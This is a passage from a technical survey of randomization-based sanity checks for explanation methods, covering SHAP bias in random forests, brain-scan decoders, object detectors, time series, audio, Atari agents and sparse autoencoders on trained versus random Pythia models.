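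Removing the multiplier breaks completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that the label randomization test conflicts with this requirement. In a linear model, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's value and is zero at its average, the scores must be wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) to satisfy completeness for every row.

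Tables also tend to have few columns, which makes similarity scores noisy. With eight features, the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.38. Adding rows only helps to a limited extent because all rows share the same randomized model. In a linear model, each weight has the same sign for every row, so 10,000 rows still reflect a single draw of the weights. It is better to randomize the model many times and average over the rows within each draw.

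### Networks and tabular transformers

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, ran both tests on a small network that predicts California house prices, with three layers of eight units and a single output. They measured how much the attributions for one input vary, rather than comparing attributions before and after randomization. The variation was either between separately trained networks (an ensemble) or between repeated runs of a network with random noise in its last layer. They expected it to grow as they randomized layers from the input upwards, and to be larger for models trained on shuffled prices.

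They tested Guided Backpropagation and LIME with ensembles and three kinds of noise. Ensembles passed both tests with both methods, whereas the noisy networks passed only three of their twelve tests. (The conclusion of the paper says that one of these, dropout, always passes, but its own table of results shows two failures on the housing data.)

A larger spread between ensemble members is evidence that the attributions depend on the weights, since a method that didn't use them would give every member the same scores. A failure is harder to interpret because the spread also depends on the size of the attributions. Random weights that make the output flatter can reduce the spread even if the attributions change completely. The label test also has a problem, because the network has only about 225 weights and biases, far too few to memorize shuffled prices for the dataset's roughly 20,000 districts.

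Guided Backpropagation's success with ensembles is consistent with its failures on images, which occurred when testers randomized layers from the output down. Hedström and colleagues had already found that the method's maps change clearly when randomization starts at the input layer instead.

Direct tests of this kind seem scarce. A limited search found no other application of either test to attributions from a tabular network between 2024 and 2026, and none to a tabular foundation model. In the closest work, Biccari and colleagues compared attention rollout in trained and random transformers that predict age from clinical measurements.

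Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are transformers pretrained on many tables. Given labelled rows as part of their input, they predict the labels of new rows without further training. Two studies from October 2026 randomized the weights of such models to examine their internal processing rather than to test attribution methods. In *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), the effective dimension of TabPFN-3's internal representations rose and then fell from layer to layer, but stayed flat when the researchers randomized either the model's 24 main blocks or all its weights.

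*The Standardization Trap* (2026) describes a way to make random copies of a model, and the method would also suit attribution tests. The researchers called every module's reset function and drew any parameters those functions missed from a normal distribution. In one model, they also redrew learned values that the software stores outside the parameter list. They fitted the standardization step beforehand, so the trained and random models received identically scaled features.

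For a foundation model, the label randomization test needs no training, because the tester can shuffle the labels in the input. This removes only what the model could learn from that particular table, whereas randomizing the weights removes its general ability to learn from tables.

This test would help interpret a result in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026). Given two informative features and a number of random ones, TabPFN concentrated its last-layer attention on the informative two. If it did the same with shuffled labels, the cause would have to be something other than the features' relationship to the labels, such as their distribution or their correlation with each other.

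### Why trees need shuffled labels

A decision tree puts each row through a series of tests on single features, such as whether income is below 30,000. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each fitted to a random sample of the rows and limited to a random subset of features at every split.

A network has a fixed structure before training and a standard distribution for its initial weights. Fitting a tree determines the structure itself, including which features it uses, so there is no untrained tree to go back to. The nearest substitute is to keep the splits and randomize the leaf values. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, prove that with a fixed structure, the SHAP score of feature i is

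φᵢ = Σ aᵢₗwₗ,

where wₗ is the value of leaf l. The coefficients aᵢₗ depend on the splits, the explained row and the background data, but not on the leaf values.

Randomizing the leaves is much like randomizing only a classifier's head. Suppose a tree has one split, on x₁. The explained row falls in a leaf with value b, the other leaf has value a, and a share q of the background rows falls in the same leaf as the explained row. The SHAP score of x₁ is (1 − q)(b − a), and every other feature scores zero. Swapping the two leaf values reverses the sign of the score but keeps its size. In larger trees the sizes do change, but features the tree never uses still score zero under any leaf values.

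A tester could also choose random features and thresholds for the splits, but the resulting trees would depend on whether a column with a thousand values is as likely to be chosen as one with two. Refitting on shuffled labels avoids this decision because it uses the same fitting procedure as the real model. It also removes all information about the outcome, including any that the original splits would otherwise preserve.

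### A null distribution for importance scores

Altmann and colleagues built a significance test on this idea in *Permutation importance* (2010). It assesses importance scores, which describe a feature's role over a whole dataset instead of in a single prediction. The name is confusing because an older measure, also called permutation importance, shuffles the values of one feature and records how far accuracy falls. The method of Altmann and colleagues shuffles the outcome:

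1. Fit a forest to the real outcome and record the importance of each feature.
2. Shuffle the outcome column and leave the features as they are.
3. Fit a new forest with the same settings and record the importances again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times.
5. Compare each feature's real importance with its own importances from the shuffled runs.

If k of B shuffled runs give a feature at least its real importance, its p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 99 runs, the p-value cannot be smaller than 0.01. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* explains that, to save computation, Altmann and colleagues fit a normal, lognormal or gamma distribution to the shuffled importances and read the p-value from its tail. The paper also notes that shuffling the outcome instead of the features has the advantage of keeping the correlations between features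 intact.

In an invented example, a postcode column has an importance of 12 on the real data and averages 11.5 in the shuffled runs, with a standard deviation of 1. A yes-or-no column has an importance of 4 on the real data and averages 1 in the shuffled runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The postcode column ranks first by raw importance, but it is only half a standard deviation above its shuffled average, while the yes-or-no column is six standard deviations above its own.

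The procedure refits the model as a label randomization test does, but Altmann and colleagues treat the importance that remains after shuffling as background noise, not as a failure of the importance measure. They judge each feature by how far its importance rises above that noise. This works even when the measure strongly favours certain features. The procedure is still in use. *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data*, for example, applies a modified version to detect hepatitis C in blood serum.

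Shuffling removes the signal from every feature at once, so the shuffled runs may exaggerate how much importance an uninformative feature can get. In the real forest, informative features take some of the splits that would otherwise go to noise. Testing 1,000 uninformative features at a threshold of 0.05 would also produce about 50 false positives.

### Uninformative features with many values

*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) ran 1,000 simulations, each with 120 rows, a binary outcome and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Since no feature was informative, all five should have received equal importance. But Gini importance, which adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the mixing of classes, strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many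 categories.

A tree can split a feature with k unordered categories in 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 1 for two categories, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. The fitting procedure tries the available splits and keeps the best, so a feature with more categories is more likely to be chosen by chance.

Strobl and colleagues found a second cause in the bootstrap, which draws each tree's rows with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and the repeats look like extra evidence. Even simple tests of association between unrelated variables gave p-values that were too low on such samples.

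A second simulation made the two-category feature informative by setting the probability that the outcome was 1 to 0.5 − r in one category and 0.5 + r in the other. Even at r = 0.2, Gini importance failed to identify this feature. The older permutation importance averages about zero for uninformative features, but it varies more from run to run for those with many categories. The table below shows how often permutation importance ranked the informative feature first. The corrected forest chooses features with a test that accounts for the number of categories, and samples rows without replacement.

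| Strength of the signal, r | Standard forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 37% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 73% |
| 0.15 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.20 | 93% | 99% |

Picking one of the five features at random would be right 20% of the time, so the standard forest's ranking was no better than chance when the signal was weakest.

*Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) repeated both simulations with SHAP, using each feature's average absolute score as its importance. SHAP had the same bias as Gini importance, though less severely. The bias also appeared in a forest that predicts who survived the Titanic sinking. The passenger's ID number received a wide range of SHAP scores, and scrambling the IDs hardly changed it. For one passenger, the ID had the second-largest effect on the predicted chance of survival, while ticket class had the fourth-largest.

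SHAP could easily fail a label randomization test here if the test compares average absolute scores, because features with many values get inflated scores whether the labels are real or shuffled. Comparing signed scores row by row would probably give a different result. Each shuffle produces a new accidental pattern, so the sign of an uninformative feature's score for a given row in one fit should be unrelated to its sign in another.

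### How overfitting produces the scores

Suppose a tree node contains two training rows, one with label 1 and one with label 0. Each row has a different ID number, so a split on ID can separate them. The split moves the prediction from 0.5 to 1 for one row and to 0 for the other, which gives ID a contribution of +0.5 or −0.5.

In an earlier preprint, Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, describes a useful formula for impurity importance. It is the average, over the training rows, of a feature's contribution multiplied by the row's label:

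(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)yᵢ.

For the two rows, this is (0.5·1 − 0.5·0)/2 = 0.25, which is the variance that the split removed. On new rows, the labels are unrelated to the ID. If half of the rows fall on each side of the split, the products average zero, so the formula correctly gives the ID no importance on held-out data.

Using held-out rows does not improve average absolute SHAP scores in the same way. A new row still gets a contribution of +0.5 or −0.5 from its ID, and taking absolute values prevents these from cancelling. In the Titanic example, using only each tree's out-of-bag rows (those it had not been fitted to) helped but did not solve the problem. Multiplying the SHAP scores of those rows by their labels before averaging removed the ID's spurious importance.

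Leaf size matters too. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) proves an upper bound on the bias of impurity importance that is inversely proportional to the minimum leaf size. In its simulations, the bias of SHAP also grew with tree depth.

### Corrections and how well they work

Loecher's 2023 correction splits the data in half, fits a forest to each half and computes two sets of SHAP scores for the same rows, one from the forest fitted to those rows and one from the other forest. For each feature, it regresses the second set on the first and multiplies the original scores by the slope. In a simulation with 240 rows, the two sets agreed closely for the informative feature, with an R² of 0.91. For the other four features, R² was 0.05 or less, so their scores shrank towards zero.

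Zhu and colleagues imagine adding a few rows with unknown labels to the leaves where these would change a SHAP score most, and keep the smallest absolute score that could result, all without fitting a second model. This penalizes small leaves. With two such rows added, a leaf with a single positive row could have a predicted probability anywhere from 0.33 to 1. For a leaf with 20 positive rows, the range is only 0.91 to 1.

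Both studies tested their corrections on simulated data with 50 features, in which feature j had j + 1 possible values. Five of the first ten features were informative. They measured the AUC, here the probability that an informative feature gets a higher importance than an uninformative one.

| Importance measure | Loecher | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | 0.10 | – |
| Permutation importance (shuffled feature) | 0.65 | – |
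| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP on out-of-bag rows | 0.73 | – |
| SHAP shrunk with a second forest | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| SHAP shrunk with out-of-bag rows | – | 0.85 |
| SHAP with imagined extra rows | – | 0.83 |

Shrinking with a second forest raised the AUC considerably for Loecher but slightly lowered it for Zhu and colleagues. This may be because Loecher let trees grow until leaves could contain a single row, while Zhu and colleagues' general protocol sets a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 rows. Trees with larger leaves overfit less, so there is less to correct, which would also explain why Zhu and colleagues' uncorrected SHAP scores did so well. Zhu and colleagues averaged only five repetitions, so the small differences they found between methods may be noise.

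The simulation is also flawed because the informative features always come from the ten with the fewest values. A measure that ignored the outcome and ranked features from fewest values to most would reach an AUC of about 0.94, higher than any method in the table. The simulation therefore cannot distinguish an unbiased measure from one biased towards features with few values. A better check for this bias is Loecher's simulation with no informative features, in which shrinking reduced the scores of all five features.

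The older permutation importance can also use held-out data. *The revival of the Gini importance?* describes a version that splits the data in half, grows a forest on each half and measures each forest's loss of accuracy on the other half.

### When the model itself has learned noise

An ID number may get high importance because the attribution method ignores the model or because the model uses the number. These forests were using it. At the strongest signal in Strobl and colleagues' simulation, the lowest possible error rate was 30%. The corrected forest reached 34% and the standard forest 40%. Uninformative features had influenced the standard forest's predictions, so an accurate account of that model had to include them.

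Loecher argued in a preprint that nonzero SHAP scores for uninformative features violate missingness, one of SHAP's defining properties. But missingness concerns features absent from the input, and every passenger had an ID. Sensitivity is the more relevant requirement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define it partly as a score of zero for features the model does not depend on, and a forest that splits on ID numbers does depend on them. Loecher (2023) accepts this distinction and describes the inflated scores as a true effect for someone who wants to understand the forest and a bias only for someone who wants to learn about the data.

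A tester can tell the two causes apart by shuffling the ID column in new rows and measuring how much the predictions change. Accuracy may stay the same even if many individual predictions change, so it is the wrong measure. If the predictions change, the model uses the ID and a high attribution score is justified; otherwise, the attribution method is at fault. As a further control, the tester can refit the forest without the ID column, then add the column back as an input that the model ignores. The column's attribution should be zero for every row.

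The right score therefore depends on what the user wants to know. A researcher looking for risk factors should use held-out labels or a shuffled-outcome null distribution, so that accidental patterns do not count. A bank explaining a rejected loan needs the uncorrected score. Loecher can rescale the shrunken scores so that they still add up to the prediction, but the rescaled scores give most of an ID number's effect to other features. If an applicant's ID number did lower the prediction, the corrected explanation would hide this fault from the bank.

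## Brain imaging, object detection, audio and time series

Researchers use convolutional networks on brain scans, sensor readings, sound and game screens as well as on photographs. If an attribution method fails on all these kinds of data, and not only on photographs, the likely cause is the architecture rather than the data. The published tests point more to the architecture. Guided Backpropagation often failed on time series, which contain no pictured objects, and its results on photographs varied with the design of the network. It did well on brain scans, where the networks had very few filters.

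### Mental states from brain scans

Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. A mental state decoder uses these recordings to predict what a person was doing or feeling. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) ran both randomization tests on decoders for three datasets. In the first, 58 people felt heat on the forearm or looked at photographs of an ex-partner or a friend, and the decoder had to distinguish "heat" from "rejection". In the second, 44 people moved their tongue or their left or right fingers or toes. In the third, 44 people saw body parts, faces, places or tools during a memory task.

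Each input was a three-dimensional map of brain activity from one trial. Neighbouring voxels tend to have similar values, as neighbouring pixels do. Unlike objects in photographs, the brains are all aligned, so a voxel has roughly the same meaning in every input. The models were convolutional, with three or four layers of three-dimensional filters, ReLUs and a fully connected output layer. The team trained ten models per dataset from different seeds, and the average test accuracies for the datasets were 89.0%, 95.6% and 84.5%.

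The nine attribution methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to an input with its response to a reference input. DeepLIFT SHAP averages the result over several references, here 50 brain maps drawn from the data.

For the weight test, the team compared trained models with completely random ones, without a cascade. For the label test, they trained models on shuffled labels for 2,000 passes through the data instead of the usual 40. These models fitted 85.1%, 98.7% and 98.4% of the shuffled labels, while accuracy on held-out data stayed near chance. At 85.1%, the heat and rejection model fell short of the 95% that Adebayo and colleagues had required.

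The similarity measure was mutual information, which for two maps with scores a and b is

I = Σ p(a, b) · ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))].

The measure is zero if a voxel's score in one map gives no information about its score in the other. Reversing every sign in a map does not change the measure, so a method cannot pass merely because its scores switch sign on a random model.

In both tests, maps from the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT SHAP changed more than maps from most other methods. SmoothGrad maps did so only in the label test. Thomas and colleagues consider that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did comparably well, and don't include LRP or Input×Gradient among the consistently good methods. These verdicts are relative, because the statistical analysis compared every method with DeepLIFT and set no threshold for passing. The team could have used the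 ten models per dataset as a retraining control, but did not.

Except for DeepLIFT SHAP, the label test separated the methods that multiply by the input from those that do not. The multiplier itself could cause this, because it raises the chance level of mutual information as it does that of rank correlation. Suppose a voxel's value x and its gradients g and g′ under two unrelated models are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The products a = xg and b = xg′ are uncorrelated, but both are small whenever x is small. Their joint density is

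p(a, b) = e⁻ʳ / (2πr), with r = √(a² + b²).

Numerical integration gives a mutual information of about 0.14, the same as for two normal variables with a correlation of 0.5. It would be zero without the multiplier, so a direct comparison with the plain gradient is unfair. But the multiplier can't be the whole explanation, because DeepLIFT SHAP also multiplies by a difference from its references.

Guided Backpropagation's good result is more surprising, because Adebayo and colleagues had found its map for an X-ray almost unchanged after full randomization. The number of filters may explain the difference. According to the theorem by Nie and colleagues, recovering the input closely takes on the order of a thousand filters if each has 27 weights, as a 3×3×3 filter does. Two of the three brain models had only eight filters per layer, and the third had 16, with 125 weights each in the first layer.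 Averages over so few filters are probably too noisy to reproduce the brain map.

An occlusion test gave nearly the opposite ranking. Thomas and colleagues set the highest-scoring voxels to zero until the model's accuracy fell to chance. This took fewer voxels with DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and Input×Gradient than with the other four methods. The test favours methods that multiply by the input, because they give low scores to voxels near zero, and setting those voxels to zero changes little.

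The team recommends DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP and Integrated Gradients for understanding a model's decisions. To study the link between brain activity and mental states, they recommend Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM for networks with ReLUs, because their maps most resembled the results of a standard statistical analysis. That analysis uses the same kind of activity maps as the model, so a method that partly copies its input would also produce maps that resemble the results. Repeating the comparison with randomized models would show how much of the resemblance comes from training.

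Gradients did less well on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) tested twelve backpropagation-based methods on simulated data whose relevant features were known. Several methods, including the widely used saliency approach, had reliability problems when the weights or labels were randomized.

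### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels the object's class. Most attribution methods explain a single number, so a tester has to choose one detection and explain either its class score or one of the four coordinates of its box, which gives five possible maps per detection. After randomization, the tester must keep explaining the same candidate box, even if the randomized model would no longer report it as an object.

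Grad-CAM needs a further change because it averages the gradient over all positions and so tends to highlight every object of the same class. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, keep a separate weight for each position:

H = max(0, Σₖ wₖ ⊙ Aₖ).

Here Aₖ is a feature map, wₖ is a smoothed map of the chosen output's gradient, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. On photographs from the COCO dataset, 77% of Grad-CAM's attribution within objects fell inside the boxes of other objects, compared with 35% for ODAM.

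Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the weight test on three convolutional detectors trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. They tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. They randomized 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the weight variables, starting from the output.

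They judged the maps of 15 detections by eye, using six criteria such as a change in texture or the presence of artifacts. A method gained or lost one point on each criterion and got a bonus point if it did well on at least one, so the highest possible score was 7.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | With SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
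| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The score for the same method varied by detector, most strongly for Guided Backpropagation. All 12 combinations formally passed, because doing well on one criterion was enough. The results section lists every method as passing, but according to the conclusion, SSD's explanations are insensitive to the weights and only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, even though the label test did not include EfficientDet-D0.

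Padmanabhan and colleagues infer that explainability depends more on the model than on the attribution method. Guided Backpropagation's score of 7 on EfficientDet-D0 has a simpler explanation. The method changes only the backward pass through ReLUs, and this model has none, so the score is that of the plain gradient.

Guided Backpropagation's maps on Faster R-CNN had a checkerboard pattern that survived randomization and kept the SSIM high. Filters that move two pixels at a time often cause such patterns. If the filter is three pixels wide, pixels along a row alternate between being covered by one filter position and by two, whatever the weights are. In two dimensions, some pixels are covered by four times as many positions as others. The brain decoders also moved their filters two voxels at a time, which may have kept some of their maps similar after randomization. SmoothGrad would be especially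 prone to this because the team averaged absolute gradients, which cannot cancel.

The label test used a version of SSD trained on sonar images of marine debris, which have local structure but lack the colours of photographs. The randomized version was trained with shuffled class labels and noise added to the box coordinates. No method failed, again by visual judgement. In the Integrated Gradients examples, the largest scores differed between the two models by more than 13 orders of magnitude. Gradients of a probability can shrink by this much when the probability is almost exactly 0 or 1, so a large change in scale doesn't show that the models relied on different features.

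### Time series

Successive values in a time series are often similar, but a time series has no object outlines. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) ran cascading randomization on two convolutional designs and six classification datasets. One design was a plain stack of convolutional layers, and the other also had residual connections. The sanity score was the negative SSIM, averaged over all randomization steps and test inputs.

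The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP did well on all datasets. LRP, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM often gave similar maps before and after randomization. Löffler and colleagues regard this as a replication of the image results. The edge-detector argument would need some adjustment for time series, which can have sudden jumps but no two-dimensional borders.

The image-recovery theorem fits better. The first layer of both networks had 16 filters, each seven time steps long. For a series with one channel, each filter has seven weights, so the layer has more than two filters for every weight in a filter. The brain models had fewer than one filter for every three weights, so Guided Backpropagation was more likely to reproduce a time series than a brain scan. The order of randomization could also explain the difference, because most steps of a cascade leave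 the lower layers intact, whereas the brain study randomized everything at once.

The convergence to a rank-one matrix that Sixt and colleagues found does not explain LRP's failure, because it applies to versions of LRP whose rules remove negative entries. The team used a different version, which Ancona and colleagues proved is almost the same as Input×Gradient in a network with ReLUs. Multiplying by the input could be responsible, but Integrated Gradients does that too and did well.

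The dataset affected the scores far more than the choice between the two designs did. After correcting for the dataset, the relative scores of the methods remained much the same, so the data seem to affect how high all the scores are more than which methods fail. Both designs were convolutional, so the comparison doesn't cover other kinds of network. The team left out simple fully connected networks and LSTMs for classification because their maps were noisy or vanished in preliminary tests.

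Averaging also hides the step at which the maps change. Similarities of 1, 1, 0 and 0 over four steps have the same average as 0.5 at every step, although in the first case randomizing the upper layers did not change the maps. Random maps also received a high sanity score, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument about noise.

### Sound and wavelets

Audio classifiers often receive a spectrogram, an image of how the strength of each frequency changes over time. A single sound can occupy several separate frequency bands, but spectrograms also have local structure and sharp borders where sounds begin. Convolutional networks that treat them as pictures could therefore produce outlines even with random weights, as they do for photographs.

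*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) explains a network with 12 convolutional layers that recognizes 50 kinds of environmental sound. The method trains a second network, the decoder, to select the parts of a recording that support the classifier's decision, and then turns the selection back into sound. In the main comparison, which measured faithfulness, the classifier kept its original prediction for 42% of recordings when it received only the selected part, against 33% with Grad-CAM and 6% with Guided Backpropagation.

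A weight test is harder to interpret for a method like this because the decoder takes the classifier's internal activations as input. If the tester randomizes the classifier and keeps the decoder, the selection may change only because the decoder was not trained on such activations. Training a new decoder for the random classifier would avoid this problem, but the tester would then also need to train two decoders for the same classifier to measure how much the selection varies between training runs.

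*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for images, sound and three-dimensional volumes. The method computes attributions for wavelets, small waves that each describe a pattern at one position and scale. The team compared faithfulness on all three kinds of data but ran the weight randomization test only on images, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the convolutional network ResNet-18.

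As Kasmi and colleagues randomized more layers, the correlation with the original attributions fell, but it fell less for the version based on Integrated Gradients than for the one based on SmoothGrad. They attribute this to a preference for coarse patterns that even random networks have. The input multiplier may be enough to explain it, because coarse wavelets in photographs usually have much larger values than fine ones, and only the Integrated Gradients version multiplies by these values. The same effect occurs in tables whose features have very different scales.

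### Agents that play Atari games

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested agents that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a convolutional network that receives screen images and estimates the value of every possible action. Game screens have sharp borders and large areas of uniform colour, so they have even simpler local structure than photographs.

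The five attribution methods all hide or alter parts of the screen and record how the output changes. Besides RISE and LIME, the team tested Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers one square at a time; Noise Sensitivity, which blurs small circles; and SARFA, which detects changes specific to the chosen action. The team ran cascading randomization on 1,000 screens per game and measured Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity. For pairs of random maps, all three measures averaged below 0.04.

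Most of the methods clearly depended on the weights. The team compared each original map with both the randomized map and a sign-reversed copy of it, and kept the higher similarity. Random signs therefore can't explain why these methods passed, though they might explain why KernelSHAP passed on text.

Noise Sensitivity changed little when only the output layer was random. Its score for a blurred area is

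S = ½‖q − q′‖²,

where q and q′ contain the values of all actions before and after blurring. Let h and h′ be the corresponding activations in the last hidden layer. If the random output weights are independent with mean 0 and variance σ², the average score for m actions is

E[S] = ½mσ²‖h − h′‖².

The lower layers alone determine this average, just as a text encoder determines the average gradient length under a random head. When Huber and colleagues changed the formula to use only the chosen action, the maps became far more sensitive to the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference.

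LIME passed on Spearman correlation and SSIM but had high HOG similarity. It divides each screen into areas and gives every pixel in an area the same score, so HOG detects the same borders between areas whatever the weights are.

Methods that passed the weight test did not always rank pixels usefully. In a separate test, the team started with a screen of random noise, restored the highest-scoring pixels first, and measured how strongly the agent preferred its original action. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps did slightly better than every method in the main comparison.

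| Study | Data | Architecture | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Functional MRI | 3D convolutional | Weights and labels | Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT SHAP most sensitive in both |
| Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal | EEG | Deep neural decoders | Weights and labels | Several methods unreliable, including saliency |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Photographs | Three convolutional detectors | Weights | All passed formally; Guided Backpropagation weakest on Faster R-CNN |
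| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Sonar images | Convolutional detector | Labels | No method failed |
| Löffler and colleagues | Time series | Two convolutional designs | Weights | LRP, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM often failed |
| Kasmi and colleagues | Photographs | Convolutional | Weights | Wavelet attributions changed, less so with Integrated Gradients |
| Huber and colleagues | Game screens | Convolutional | Weights | Most passed; Noise Sensitivity largely ignored the output layer |

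## Comparing trained and random language models

A text classifier chooses from a few classes, so a tester can easily explain the same class in the trained and the random model. A generative model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and with random weights its output is meaningless. The tester must therefore choose an output before randomizing the weights and explain that same output in both models. There seem to be no published weight randomization tests of token scores in generative models, but several studies have compared trained and random language models by examining their internal features.

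### Fixing the answer in advance

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a trained model may continue with "Paris" and its randomized copy with "gearbox". If the tester explained each model's answer, the attribution scores could differ merely because the words differ. Explaining "Paris" in both models is better, even though a random model may give it a probability of only about 1 in 50,000.

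The definition of token attribution in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) makes this easy, because the generated text Y is an input to the attribution method, along with the model and the prompt X. The tester can save the trained model's answer and use it for both models. For an answer of several tokens, a natural quantity to explain is

log p(Y | X) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where the model predicts each token from the prompt and the saved answer tokens before it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also builds its scores from these conditional probabilities. The logarithm is useful here because the gradient of a probability near 1/50,000 is tiny.

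Some token scores don't need a target word. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define three scores of the form ‖vᵀJₜ‖, where Jₜ holds the derivatives of the model's final vector y with respect to the embedding of token t. They differ in the direction v:

- Semantic Scope uses the target word's row in the output matrix, which turns y into one score per vocabulary token.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step changes the whole next-token distribution most.
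- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, which measures a token's influence on how certain the prediction is.

Some effects of randomization on these scores follow from their formulas. Replacing only the output matrix is like replacing a classifier's head, so the Semantic Scope ranking may stay similar, as gradient-length rankings often did with BERT-type classifiers. Temperature Scope scores cannot change, because neither y nor Jₜ depends on the output matrix (unless the model also uses it as the embedding table). In a freshly initialized model, if the final normalization's gains are all 1 and its biases 0, y has the same length for every input. Every Temperature Scope score is then zero, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilizing term, so comparing these scores with the trained model's is meaningless.

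The last prompt token, like [CLS] in BERT, may get a high score because of its position, whatever the model's weights, so the tester should report similarities with and without it.

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that randomized a generative model's weights to test its token scores. Researchers usually test new methods by removing tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measures the change in the probability of the correct next token. Liu and colleagues also removed tokens, and found that Fisher and Temperature Scope significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of six language models and two datasets. But removal tests do not measure how much a ranking depends on learned weights. A method that always favoured the last few tokens might do fairly well, since the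 next word often depends on them, yet it would rank the tokens identically in a random model.

### How sparse autoencoders describe a model

There is more evidence about internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite one layer's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For an activation vector x, its encoder computes

z = σ(Ax + a),

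where A and a are learned and σ sets most entries of z to zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as approximately Dz + b. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Researchers hope that the features correspond to concepts, such as legal language or DNA sequences.

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many to describe by hand. In automated interpretability, a language model generates a description of each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. In one version, called fuzzing, the model receives texts with marked tokens and predicts whether the marks match the feature's activity. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 at chance.

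### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and only 32 were active on any token. For the largest model, this comes to 262,144 features, of which about one in 8,000 is active at a time. The study compared five versions of each model:

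| Version | Input embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomized, including embeddings | Noise matched to the trained mean and variance | Matched noise |
| Randomized, excluding embeddings | Trained | Matched noise, except for the trained output matrix |
| Initial | Pythia's weights before training | Pythia's weights before training |
| Noise control | Fresh noise at every position | Trained |

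Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions for 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed in larger models. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

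The interpretability score was also a poor guide to the quality of the autoencoder. On Pythia-1b, Heap and colleagues tested a much smaller autoencoder, with twice as many features as dimensions and four features active at a time. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its interpretability scores were similar.

Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not by itself show that an autoencoder's features reflect learned computation. They do not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

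### Why a random transformer has features that people can describe

In a random transformer, a word always enters as the same vector, and residual connections carry that vector to later layers. An autoencoder can therefore give a common word its own feature, even if the model has learned nothing about the word's meaning.

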